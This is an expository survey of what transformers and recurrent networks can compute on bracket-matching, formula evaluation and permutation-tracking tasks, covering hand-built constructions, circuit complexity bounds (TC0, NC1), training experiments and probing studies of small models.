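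A two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights can correctly determine whether a string of any length contains an odd or even number of 1s. The first layer averages over the string to find how many 1s it contains, and the second tests whether that number is odd or even. The sign of the final score gives the answer, but when the number of tokens n is even, the size of the score is only 2 tanh(c) / n², where c is a positive constant. With 1,000 tokens, the probability of the correct answer is at most 50.00005 per cent.

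Layer normalization can restore the confidence by subtracting the mean from a vector and dividing by the standard deviation. If the network writes its score s next to its negative, the vector (s, −s) becomes (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for any nonzero s, however small. A tiny change in s around zero can reverse the result, so the operation is not Lipschitz-continuous and falls outside Hahn's assumptions. Chiang and Cholak proved that with exact layer normalization, any transformer that recognises a language can be adapted to do so with a loss as close to zero as one likes.

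In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.00001, a score of 0.001 becomes only 0.30, and a score of 0.00001 becomes 0.003. When Chiang and Cholak ran their transformers with such a constant, the loss was lower than without normalization but still grew with length.

Multiplying all attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, removes the fixed limits on the scores. A token whose original score is 2 higher than all the others then gets n² times the weight of each, enough to outweigh all of them together at any length. This scaling helped trained transformers generalize to longer strings in a task that depends only on the first symbol, and it also helped in machine translation.

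### Cancelling the innermost pairs

Yao and colleagues instead limited the nesting depth and asked how many layers a transformer needs. Their first construction recognises Dyck-(k,D) using hard attention and D + 1 layers. It crosses out adjacent brackets that match, then matching pairs that have become adjacent, as a person might on paper.

Each token's vector holds its bracket type, whether it opens or closes, its position i/n, and two flags, one for "matched" and one for "error". In each of the first D layers, one head copies the token's own vector and two others find the nearest unmatched tokens to its left and right. The left-hand search gives position j the score

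j/n − mⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 if the token already has a match and 0 if not. The first term favours later positions, and the second puts every matched token below every unmatched one. An opening bracket then compares itself with the token on its right, and a closing bracket with the one on its left. If the two form a pair of the same type, they become matched. If one opens and the other closes but their types differ, the error flag goes up. Otherwise nothing changes until the next layer.

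Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with the string `(())(()())`. The first layer cancels the pairs at positions 2 and 3, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. No unmatched brackets then remain between positions 1 and 4 or between positions 5 and 10, so the second layer cancels both pairs. A third layer checks that every bracket has a match and that there are no errors. A thousand copies of this string in a row would still take three layers, because each layer works on all the innermost pairs at once. In `([)]`, the first layer finds an error because a round closing bracket follows the square opening one.

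A model that writes text from left to right cannot use this method directly, because the computation at an opening bracket would need tokens that do not exist yet.

### Finding the stack top in two layers

The second construction reads only from the current and earlier positions, and it needs two layers for any D. The first layer computes the depth at every token, and the second uses these depths to find the top of the stack.

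In the prefix `()[{}`, the next closing bracket must be `]`. The method has to reject `{`, the most recent opening bracket, and `(`, which is at the same depth as `[`, because both are already closed.

In the first layer, a head gives equal weight to every token so far and averages their values, which are +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Ignoring the start-of-string token, the average at position i is the depth divided by i. In the string `()(()`, for example, the depth at position 5 is 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the average is 0.2.

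These averages are hard to compare because a depth of 1 appears as 1 at position 1, 0.33 at position 3 and 0.2 at position 5. The feed-forward network therefore combines two numbers, d/i and (D + 2 − d)/i, where d is the depth and i is the position. With D = 2, a depth of 1 gives (0.33, 1) at position 3 and (0.2, 0.6) at position 5. These pairs differ only in length, so after a step that keeps the mean at zero, layer normalization scales both to the same vector, (0.32, 0.95), whereas other depths give vectors in different directions.

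The second layer then compares these vectors. Reading from position i, the score of position j is

20D² (vᵢ · vⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

where v is the depth vector and o is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 1 if the depths are the same and smaller if they differ. The factor 20D² makes a difference in depth outweigh the other two terms, which favour opening brackets and later positions. With n = 5, the scores from the last position are:

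| Position | Token | Average from layer one | Depth | Depth vector | Score in layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | (0.32, 0.95) | 82.2 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | 76.3 |
| 3 | `[` | 0.33 | 1 | (0.32, 0.95) | **82.6** |
| 4 | `{` | 0.5 | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 74.4 |
| 5 | `}` | 0.2 | 1 | (0.32, 0.95) | 81.0 |

The head attends to the square bracket because the curly one has the wrong depth and the round one comes earlier. The network can therefore predict `]`. It can also predict any opening bracket, because the depth is still below D. At depth 0, the head would attend to the start token instead, which means the string may end.

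Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but the head in the second layer has to attend to a single position. An ordinary softmax over the five scores would put only 53 per cent of the weight on the square bracket and 36 per cent on the round one. In longer strings, the gap between the top two scores can shrink to 2/n. Yao and colleagues note for their first construction that softmax can imitate hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a factor that grows slightly faster than n. The same scaling would work here.

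A transformer's vector for each token needs only about log₂(k) numbers, whatever the depth limit D, whereas a recurrent network's state has to grow with D · log₂(k). But the transformer stores a vector for every token, so it isn't smaller overall, and its running time grows with the square of the input length.

### Why the results do not conflict

For hard attention, the difference is nesting depth. Hahn's proof uses strings that begin with a long run of opening brackets, as much as a fifth of the input, so their nesting depth grows with their length. Dyck-(k,D) caps nesting depth at D, so it contains no such strings beyond a certain length. The cancelling construction would need more layers as these strings got longer, which is consistent with the proof that no fixed number of layers is enough.

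Soft attention does not require a depth limit. Yao and colleagues extend the two-layer construction to Dyck-k of any depth by giving the network n and using it in place of D. This works because layer normalization can enlarge a difference by a factor that grows with n, cancelling the 1/n in Hahn's argument. However, the depth vectors become harder to tell apart, because their products may differ from 1 by as little as about 1/n². Yao and colleagues therefore doubt that training would find this version.

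Precision also has to grow with input length. Both constructions use numbers with about log₂(n) bits for n tokens, or 20 bits for a million. Yao and colleagues proved that hard attention needs precision to grow at least this fast, even when brackets nest only two deep. With fewer bits, a vector of fixed width cannot give every position its own code. Their proof adapts Hahn's method by fixing symbols in matched pairs, so the depth never exceeds two.

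More restricted models can fail at equally shallow nesting. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) analyses a logic whose formulas can refer to "some earlier position" and "the previous position". With one type of bracket, these formulas can define the set of correctly nested strings of depth 1, but not the set of depth up to 2.

Attention may not need to search for the stack top at all. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) proves that counting over the tokens so far is enough for Dyck-(k,D), but not for unbounded Dyck-2. Suppose a model keeps a separate count for each combination of bracket type and depth. In `()[{}`, the round brackets at depth 1 have one opening and one closing, while the square ones have an opening but no closing, so the open bracket at depth 1 must be square. This takes k × D counts, so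 it works only if depth has a limit.

### Why one layer is not enough

With a single layer, attention has to choose where to read before the network has worked out any depths. In their 2024 comparison of transformers and recurrent networks, Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that this makes even Dyck-(2,2) expensive. A one-layer transformer that recognises it on strings of N symbols must satisfy

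m · H ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log₂ N))

where m is the width, H the number of heads and p the number of bits in each number.

In the proof, two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, share the work of running the transformer. Alice has the tokens at odd positions and Bob has those at even positions. For each head, each of them adds up the weights and weighted values of their own tokens. They then exchange these totals and combine them to get the attention output. This takes 3m(p + log₂ N)H bits of communication, however they divide the string.

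Checking the brackets, however, takes at least N − 1 bits. In a correct string of depth at most 2, exactly one bracket is open just before each of Bob's symbols. If Alice's next symbol is an opening bracket, or the string ends, Bob's symbol must close that bracket. If Alice's next symbol is a closing bracket, Bob's must be the opening bracket that matches it. Alice's half therefore determines Bob's. There are 2^(N−1) correct strings, each with a different half for Alice, so Alice and Bob cannot always confirm that their halves fit by exchanging fewer bits.

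This argument does not apply to recurrent networks because they read from left to right. If Alice had the first half of the string and Bob the second, she would only have to tell him about the brackets still open, of which there are at most two. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that the method cannot give a similar bound for two-layer transformers.

In their experiments, a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 was almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols but struggled with longer ones. Two-layer transformers and LSTMs with a width of only 64 were almost perfect up to 400. The bound does not explain the one-layer model's failure, because with 16-bit numbers it only requires m · H to be at least 6 at a length of 400, and this minimum does not pass 1,000 until the strings have nearly 100,000 symbols. A one-layer transformer seems to become hard to train for this task well before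 the strings are long enough to make it too narrow in theory.

### Working out positions from the start token

Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, showed that transformers can handle Dyck-k with no depth limit and without position codes such as i/n. Their networks use three layers to generate Dyck-k and five to recognise it, with width that grows only with log k.

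These transformers get positions from the start token and the rule that each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head gives every token the same score. At the first bracket, it divides its attention between two tokens, so the start token gets half the weight. The start token gets a third at the second bracket and a tenth at the ninth, so its share determines the position. The second layer can then calculate the depth, and the third can find the latest earlier position with the same depth, much as in the two-layer construction.

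Recognition takes two more layers because the network also has to check the closing brackets it has already read. An opening bracket and the bracket that closes it have different depths, 1 and 0 in the string `()`, so the network calculates both the depth and the depth plus one. The fourth layer uses these values to check each closing bracket, but its result is reliable only if everything before that bracket was correct. The fifth layer therefore combines all the earlier checks and tests whether the final depth is zero.

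Hayakawa and Sato also use a stricter definition of generation than Hewitt and colleagues. The network must get arbitrarily close to the actual probability of each next token, rather than just keep the probabilities of legal tokens above a threshold. To meet this definition, they assume infinite precision and an unusual placement of layer normalization, in the middle of the feed-forward network. They leave open whether ordinary floating-point numbers would be enough.

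### Grammars with different kinds of phrases

Brackets follow one simple rule, but a grammar for a language may have many kinds of phrases. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the layer-by-layer approach to such grammars when every sentence has the same number of levels, d. Its transformer has d ordinary layers followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers, and can make the total probability it gives to illegal next words as small as desired.

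The ordinary layers work from the bottom up. At each level, attention gathers the parts of a phrase and a feed-forward network looks up the rule that produces them. If a rule makes a noun phrase from an article and a noun, the network replaces the two symbols with one, which the next layer can use as part of a larger phrase. The extra feed-forward layers then work from the top down to compute which words could come next.

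Each head's grouping of positions has to be fixed in advance, so the network needs a separate head in every layer for each possible tree shape. If the top node has three children, and every node between it and the words has two or three, there are 1,728 possible shapes with three levels and about 6.6 billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for real text.

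Their grammars also exclude recursion and produce only finitely many sentences. Dyck-(k,D) does not fit these restrictions, because even with a depth limit a string can have any number of brackets side by side. The cancelling construction handles such strings easily, since all brackets follow the same rule and attention can find the nearest unmatched one wherever it is.

### What training finds

Yao and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to match brackets through training, without hand-set weights. They trained small transformers with one attention head to predict the next token in 16 languages, which combined 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types with a maximum depth of 3, 5, 10 or 15. Test strings were up to twice as long as those in training. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model gave the right closing bracket more than 80 per cent of the total probability it assigned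 to closing brackets.

In every language tested, transformers with two layers and the position code i/n scored above 99.9 per cent on strings of the training lengths and above 94 per cent on longer ones. Some of these strings had more than 3,000 tokens, so the loss of confidence that Hahn's theorem predicts for transformers was not yet a serious problem at those lengths.

The LSTMs scored below 80 per cent on three languages, those with (k,D) = (32,15), (128,10) and (128,15). By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, their LSTM construction needs 210, 200 and 300 hidden units for these languages, more than for any of the other 13. No transformer or LSTM in the experiment had a width above 50. On Dyck-(8,10), the transformer passed 95 per cent on longer strings at a width of 30, and the LSTM did so at 50. The experiment therefore supports the claim that transformers need less width, but it does not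 show that LSTMs cannot learn the three languages on which they scored below 80 per cent.

The choice of position code mattered more than the number of layers. On Dyck-(8,10), transformers with two or more layers were almost perfect at the training lengths whether the code was learned, built from sines and cosines, or a simple fraction. On longer strings, only those using the fraction stayed almost perfect. Learned codes did not exist for the new positions, and sine and cosine codes took values that had not occurred in training. On Wikipedia text, however, a model using the fraction predicted missing words slightly less well than one with learned codes.

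Hayakawa and Sato found a similar trade-off with eight bracket types. Transformers with position codes were more accurate up to the training limit of 700 tokens but got much worse between 700 and 840, where those without codes lost only a little accuracy. Removing the start token made no noticeable difference, even though the main construction depends on it.

Trained transformers can still fail on longer strings when the test is stricter. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, and all six that apply to brackets predict that bounded-depth Dyck languages are easy. Four-layer transformers did learn them when training and test strings had the same length. But when the researchers trained models on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, no model got at least 90 per cent of whole answers right at every size, with any of the nine kinds of position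 code they tried. Compared with the test by Yao and colleagues, this one used much shorter training strings, increased the length eightfold instead of twofold, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single mistake.

With one bracket type and no depth limit, at least one of their models passed the test on longer strings, but none passed with two types. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers in earlier experiments also succeeded on Dyck-1 but struggled with more bracket types. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large pretrained language models with written reasoning turned off, and none reached 90 per cent at size 128 on any of the bracket tasks.

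## Computing the value of a nested expression

Even without arithmetic, evaluating a nested expression seems to be harder than matching its brackets. Take this one:

```
not(and(true, or(false, true)))
```

A machine needs only the depths to match the brackets, as in the two-layer transformer. The depth at each position is a separate sum over the symbols so far, so a parallel machine can compute all the depths at once and then match all the pairs at once.

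A nested expression has to be evaluated from the inside outward. In `not(and(true, or(false, true)))`, `or` gives true, so `and` has two true inputs and also gives true, which `not` turns into false. Changing the last `true` to `false` would change all three results without moving any brackets.

Working outward one level at a time takes one round per level, but levels can be combined before the inner result is known. For example, `and(true, x)` equals x, so `not(and(true, x))` reduces to `not(x)`. Any combination of levels reduces to a single simple operation, because an operation on one unknown truth value can only keep it, reverse it, or replace it with true or with false. Combining neighbouring levels in pairs halves their number each round, so a chain of 1,024 levels takes ten rounds.

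Ten rounds is still more than two, and the number of rounds grows with the length of the chain, whereas a transformer has the same number of layers for every input. Whether a better method could use a fixed number of rounds depends on how two classes of circuit, TC0 and NC1, are related.

### TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from the outputs of earlier gates. The number of gate layers measures how long a parallel computation takes. Each input length has its own circuit, whose size may grow no faster than a fixed power of that length.

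In TC0, the number of gate layers is the same for every input length, and a gate can read any number of bits. The circuits use "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus majority gates, which make counting possible by outputting 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC1, a gate reads at most two bits, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. An output that depends on a million inputs needs about 20 layers of two-input gates. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a small network of two-input gates can replace each majority gate.

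Dyck-k is in TC0 for any number of bracket types. Majority gates compute the depth at every position. For each pair of positions, other gates check whether the two brackets match, meaning that the later one is the first to return the depth to its value before the earlier one opened. The last few layers check that the types agree in every matched pair, that the depth never falls below zero and that it ends at zero. A string of n symbols has fewer than n² pairs to check, and the number of layers does not depend on n.

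Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas, which combine true and false as in the opening example, is complete for NC1. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could evaluate Boolean formulas, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single forward pass of a fixed-layer transformer can compute only functions in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this limit, which are that the number of layers is fixed and each number inside the network has about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in a fixed number of gate layers.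 Running the model a fixed number of times doesn't remove the limit, because the total number of layers is still fixed.

So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can evaluate formulas of every length in one forward pass. This limit doesn't apply to formulas whose nesting depth is at most some fixed D, because evaluating them level by level, from the inside out, takes at most D rounds.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but the question still appears to be open in December 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven, and Altabaa and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture in October. AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory that year, but apparently not this one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing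 claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Algebraic circuits only add and multiply, so they may be much weaker than ordinary ones. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

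Even if the conjecture is true, knowing that a problem is in TC0 guarantees little about whether a transformer will learn to solve it. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s is in TC0, yet the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on this problem could not fit even their training data. The researchers also compared seven theories and found that, across them, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that a task is easy.

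The limit also does not mean that a model will fail on most formulas. `or(true, …)` is true whatever the dots stand for, and a model can skip large parts of many formulas in this way. For a task in which no part can be skipped, researchers use permutations.

### Keeping track of five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The task is to find where each cup ends up. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so there is little to remember, but the result depends on every instruction and on the order in which the instructions come.

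This problem is also complete for NC1, because rearrangements can encode logic. Three cups are enough to see how. Let "x is true" stand for swapping the first two cups and "y is true" for swapping the last two. Now do x's swap, do y's swap, undo x's swap and undo y's swap, leaving out the swaps of anything that is false. A swap undoes itself, so the cups start as A B C and end like this:

| x | y | Orders along the way | Final order |
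|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | B A C, B C A, C B A | C A B |
| true | false | B A C | A B C |
| false | true | A C B | A B C |
| false | false | none | A B C |

The order changes only if x and y are both true, which is what `and` requires. Nesting one `and` inside another requires using the inner result as an instruction in the next round. Three cups are too few because the first round results in a rotation of all three cups, and two such rotations have the same effect in either order, so doing both and then undoing both always leaves the cups unchanged. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that with five cups the method works at any nesting depth. Each level of nesting makes the list of instructions about four times as long, but NC1 circuits have only logarithmically many layers, so the list's length stays polynomial in the input size.

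He and colleagues use the group A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. If each instruction is a random member of the group, all 60 final results are equally likely and guessing is right 1.7 per cent of the time. Citing earlier work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, they say that no TC0 circuit can do more than negligibly better than guessing on long lists. This must also depend on the conjecture, because an unconditional proof would separate TC0 from NC1. But it is a much stronger statement than the one about formulas, which allows a model to be right almost all the time.

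He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 group elements. Models that answered in one forward pass were accurate only on short lists, and their accuracy fell to the predicted level on longer ones. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists. The portion of a list that a model tracked correctly levelled off at a value set by its number of layers. Models that wrote out the running product solved lists of every length tested.

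### Linear recurrent networks

A recurrent network seems well suited to this task, since it can store the current order of the cups in seven bits and update it at each token. The nonlinear networks of the 2010s can do exactly that, but they are slow to train. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, train faster because they leave out the squashing function:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Two successive updates of this form combine into a single update of the same form, so a parallel machine can combine them in pairs, as with the levels of a formula. In S4, an early state-space model, the matrix A is the same for every token. In Mamba it depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so it only multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number.

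William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that this simplification limits what the models can compute. They proved that S4, Mamba and similar models are in TC0, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, these models cannot track five cups over arbitrarily long lists of swaps any more than transformers can. The limit comes from the matrices, because diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, while reversing two overlapping swaps changes where the cups end up. In the experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers all needed more layers for longer lists of A5 elements. A simple nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer, as did a version of S4 with a full matrix that depended on the token.

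Mamba has an even simpler weakness, which is that its state cannot alternate on a long run of identical tokens. The numbers on its diagonal lie between 0 and 1, so each entry of the state either settles towards a fixed value or keeps moving in one direction. But the value of `not(not(not(x)))` alternates with every additional `not`. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2025) addressed this by allowing eigenvalues down to −1. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the entries on the diagonal. With this change, Mamba learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, which only requires multiplying the state by −1 at each 1 to flip its sign.

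DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, gained more from the change because its matrices are not diagonal. They have the form

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the token, and β was originally between 0 and 1. The eigenvalue in the direction of k is 1 − β, so allowing β to reach 2 lets it reach −1. Take a state with two entries, β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix then has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, and it swaps the two entries. With larger states, it can swap any two entries and leave the rest alone, just like an instruction to swap two cups.

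One such matrix per token makes only one swap. In 2025, Siems and colleagues introduced DeltaProduct, which multiplies several such matrices together for each token. Four are enough for any rearrangement of five objects. Two are enough for A5, because its 60 members correspond to the rotations of an icosahedron, and any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections. In the same year, Bo Peng and colleagues proved that RWKV-7, a language model with a similarly rich update, can recognise every regular language with a fixed number of layers. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

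Dyck-(k,D) is one of these languages because only finitely many stacks can occur. But Yash Sarrof, Yana Veitsman and Michael Hahn had already proved in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) that models with only non-negative eigenvalues can match brackets of bounded depth, using close to the minimum memory. One layer can count the depth, and the next can store the type of the latest bracket opened at each depth. Each new opening bracket overwrites the previous one at its depth, so the stored values never have to alternate or change places. The richer updates matter for computing values, as in a long chain of `not`s.

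Despite these gains, training can still be done in parallel. In a 2026 paper on why linear recurrent networks are easier to parallelize, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved that networks with DeltaNet's kind of matrix can solve NC1-complete problems. They also proved that circuits that add and multiply can carry out these networks' whole computation in logarithmically many layers.

A better update rule does not increase how much a network's state can store, however. Suppose that a text lists the truth values of 10,000 variables and then asks for one of them. When a recurrent network reaches the question, it can no longer read the list, so its state must already hold all 10,000 values, since the question could be about any of them. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that any recurrent network, whatever its update rule, needs a state of at least N/p numbers to look up one of N items, where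 p is the number of bits per number. For this list, that means at least 625 16-bit numbers. A one-layer transformer can do the same lookup with a width that grows only with log N, because it can still read the list when it reaches the question. Evaluating an expression with named variables requires both looking up their values and combining them in the right order.

### What more layers buy

C-RASP is a small programming language that theorists use to study transformers, because every C-RASP program translates directly into a transformer. A program can move information between positions only by counting the positions so far that meet some condition. In Dyck-1, for example, it can check that the depth never falls below zero by counting the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* notes that C-RASP cannot express palindromes or formula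 evaluation, just as it cannot express Dyck-2.

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang proved that C-RASP programs with more layers can always do things that programs with fewer cannot. For example, recognizing strings of alternating blocks, such as some a's, then some b's, then some a's again, takes more layers as the number of blocks grows. The result also applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. When Yang and his colleagues trained transformers without position codes on these tasks, the theory correctly predicted how many layers the models needed to handle longer strings.

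Blocks in a row are not nested. C-RASP also leaves out much of what attention can do, because it has no way to select which positions to read based on token content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP needs programs of exponential size for a retrieval task that ordinary attention solves efficiently. They also trained small transformers on k-hop induction, a task that involves following a chain of references through the text. Based on C-RASP, this task should be hard, but the models learned it and also handled longer inputs.

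The limit on evaluating formulas remains for any fixed number of layers. A looped transformer avoids this limit by running the same block of layers more times on longer inputs, which needs no additional weights. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of repetitions grows with log N, for an input of N tokens, a looped transformer can recognise every regular language, which includes tracking the five cups. A million tokens would take about 20 repetitions, times a constant.

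*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* proves that this is also enough to evaluate Boolean formulas, provided that each operator comes after its inputs. In this notation, `and(true, or(false, true))` becomes

```
true false true or and
```

A few ordinary layers first locate each operator's inputs. The inputs of `or` are the second and third symbols, and the inputs of `and` are the first symbol and the result of `or`. In each repetition, the transformer computes the value of every operator whose input values are known, so `or` gets its value in the first repetition and `and` in the second. For lopsided formulas with long chains of operators, the proof uses a method that halves the unresolved depth at each repetition. The transformer stores each operator's value at that operator's position, so it needs no extra space.

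### Grammars that allow several readings

The groupings are explicit in a formula, but in a general context-free language the model also has to determine them. The proof for these languages uses padding, blank tokens at the end of the input that give the transformer more positions to work in.

The basic questions are whether a given stretch of tokens could be a phrase of a given type, and an input of N tokens has about N² stretches. Building longer phrases from shorter ones could take N rounds if the structure is lopsided. The method instead cuts the tree of phrases at a point where no remaining piece has more than half of it, which is possible in any tree. It then cuts the pieces in the same way until they are trivial, which takes about 2 log₂ N steps.

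The transformer needs a lot of padding because the computation cuts phrases out of the middle of larger ones. Each cut leaves a phrase with a gap, which takes four positions to describe, two for its ends and two for the edges of the gap. There are about N⁴ of these phrases and about N² places to make the next cut in each, so the number of blank padding tokens is on the order of N⁶. For a 100-token input, that is about a trillion.

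If a grammar is unambiguous, meaning it allows at most one structure for each string, the number of blank tokens falls to N³, or a million for the same input. Parsers for programming languages rely on such grammars. The method works upwards from single tokens. In each round, it checks whether a phrase follows, through some chain of steps, from phrases it has already found. Because the grammar is unambiguous, at most one chain can link any two phrases, so the possible chains form a tree. Checking them amounts to evaluating a large formula made of `or`s, which takes log N repetitions. There are about log N rounds, so the total is log² N repetitions, or around 100 instead of 10 for a thousand tokens.

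If each phrase also contains at most one smaller phrase, as in a palindrome, N² padding and log N repetitions are enough. These figures all assume that some attention heads can attend to later tokens. If none can, as in a language model, the proofs require N times as much padding, or N⁷, N⁴ and N³.

The experiments used much less padding relative to N. For each language, the table gives the best percentage accuracy from five training runs.

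| Language | Fixed layers | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Dyck-1 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck-2 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, operators between inputs | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, operators after inputs | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain, eight points, is on formulas with the operators after their inputs. This fits the theory, in which looping helps with this notation and padding isn't necessary. The looped models still got a quarter of these formulas wrong, although it is proven that a looped transformer can evaluate them all correctly. With the operators between the inputs, as is usual, looping alone made the result slightly worse. The theory does not explain the four-point gain on Dyck-2, since a fixed number of layers can already recognise that language in principle. Looping and padding may just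 make a solution easier to find in training.

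## Small transformers trained on brackets: which signals they use

A transformer that closes brackets correctly may be finding the most recent unclosed bracket, keeping counts, or following a rule that works only on strings like those in training. All three methods can be equally accurate on such strings, so researchers look inside small trained networks, first for signals they can read and then for signals whose removal changes the output.

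Sharma and colleagues did both with transformers that have two layers and one attention head per layer. They measured long-distance accuracy, which covers only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. Their base models, with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers, scored at least 98.2 per cent on Dyck-(20,10). Models trained on four harder versions, with 20 to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of 10 to 18, all scored above 99.8 per cent.

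### Reading depth, distance and the stack top

The depth probe is a weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector after the final layer. In a base model of width 64, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and explained 44 per cent of the variation. In the harder versions, they explained 71 to 89 per cent.

A second probe estimated how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. Sharma and colleagues say this distance is also decodable, but the evidence is weak because the correlation was 0.35 and the estimates had larger errors than guessing the average distance every time.

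Both probes performed poorly on unfamiliar strings. When the depth probe was trained on strings no deeper than 4 and tested on strings that reached a depth of at least 8, the correlation fell to 0.38, and guessing the average depth would again have been more accurate. The transformer still closed at least 99.4 per cent of the long-distance brackets in these strings correctly.

The attention weights show the top of the stack directly, without a probe. When a closing bracket is due, the head in the second layer of the width-64 base models puts 98 to 99.7 per cent of its weight on the most recent unclosed bracket, compared with about 1.3 per cent if it attended equally to every position. A probe on the residual stream could also identify the type of that bracket with 100 per cent accuracy, even on longer or deeper strings than it was trained on.

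### Three interventions

To test whether the network uses depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found. If P projects a vector h onto those directions, the intervention is

h′ = h − P h

which sets that part of the vector to zero and leaves the rest alone. For comparison, they also removed random sets of directions of the same size.

For the stack top, they masked a single attention link by setting the score of the correct opening bracket to minus infinity. This reduced its weight to zero and redistributed the attention among the other positions. The table shows the resulting drop in long-distance accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

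| What they removed | Models | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded depth direction | harder versions | 0.000 |
| Decoded distance, 2 dimensions | base | 0.000 |
| Random subspace, 2 dimensions | base | 0.197 |
| Link to the stack top | harder versions | 0.967 |
| Random attention link | harder versions | 0.014 |

Removing the decoded distance did less damage than removing random directions. This was still true with 8 dimensions, where the loss was 0.015 for the decoded distance and 0.485 for random directions. At 32 dimensions, half the model's width, the losses were 0.458 and 0.751.

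The third intervention, activation patching, locates the step at which the network retrieves the opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then copied one internal vector from a run on the original string into the run on the altered string and checked whether this restored the correct prediction.

At the position where the closing bracket was due, a vector from just before the second layer's attention never restored the prediction, while one from just after it always did. Sharma and colleagues point out that the second result was guaranteed, because no later step reads from other positions. The first result is more informative because it means that the first layer had not yet brought the opening bracket's type to that position.

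### Whether depth goes unused

These networks may still use depth, even though removing it from their final vectors did no harm. In the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, attention uses depth only to find the top of the stack, and the network can then choose the closing bracket without depth. Removing depth from the final vectors of such a network would therefore do no harm either.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of this arrangement when they instead removed the decoded directions from the queries and keys of the second layer. The attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. Changing only the queries or only the keys also reduced it a lot. Keeping only the decoded directions was also harmful, so they help to steer attention but cannot do it alone. Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for this test.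 This is a weakness because removing 8 random dimensions from the residual stream reduced the model's accuracy by almost half.

Removing a probe's directions can also miss a signal that the network certainly uses. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction from which their probe read the type of the top bracket, performance fell much less than when they masked the link. Yet the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the stream must contain the type for the network to choose a closing bracket. The removal must have left enough of that signal for the network to use, and removing a depth probe's directions may do the same.

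The choice of score also affects whether a test detects a network's use of depth. Depth determines whether another opening bracket is allowed and whether the string may end. A network could use depth for both decisions, but a score that covers only closing brackets would not change if the depth signal disappeared.

The stronger finding, about the stack top, has an exception. Another base model, which differed only in its random starting weights, was about as accurate but did its retrieval in the first layer, so masking a link in the second layer would presumably have revealed little about it.

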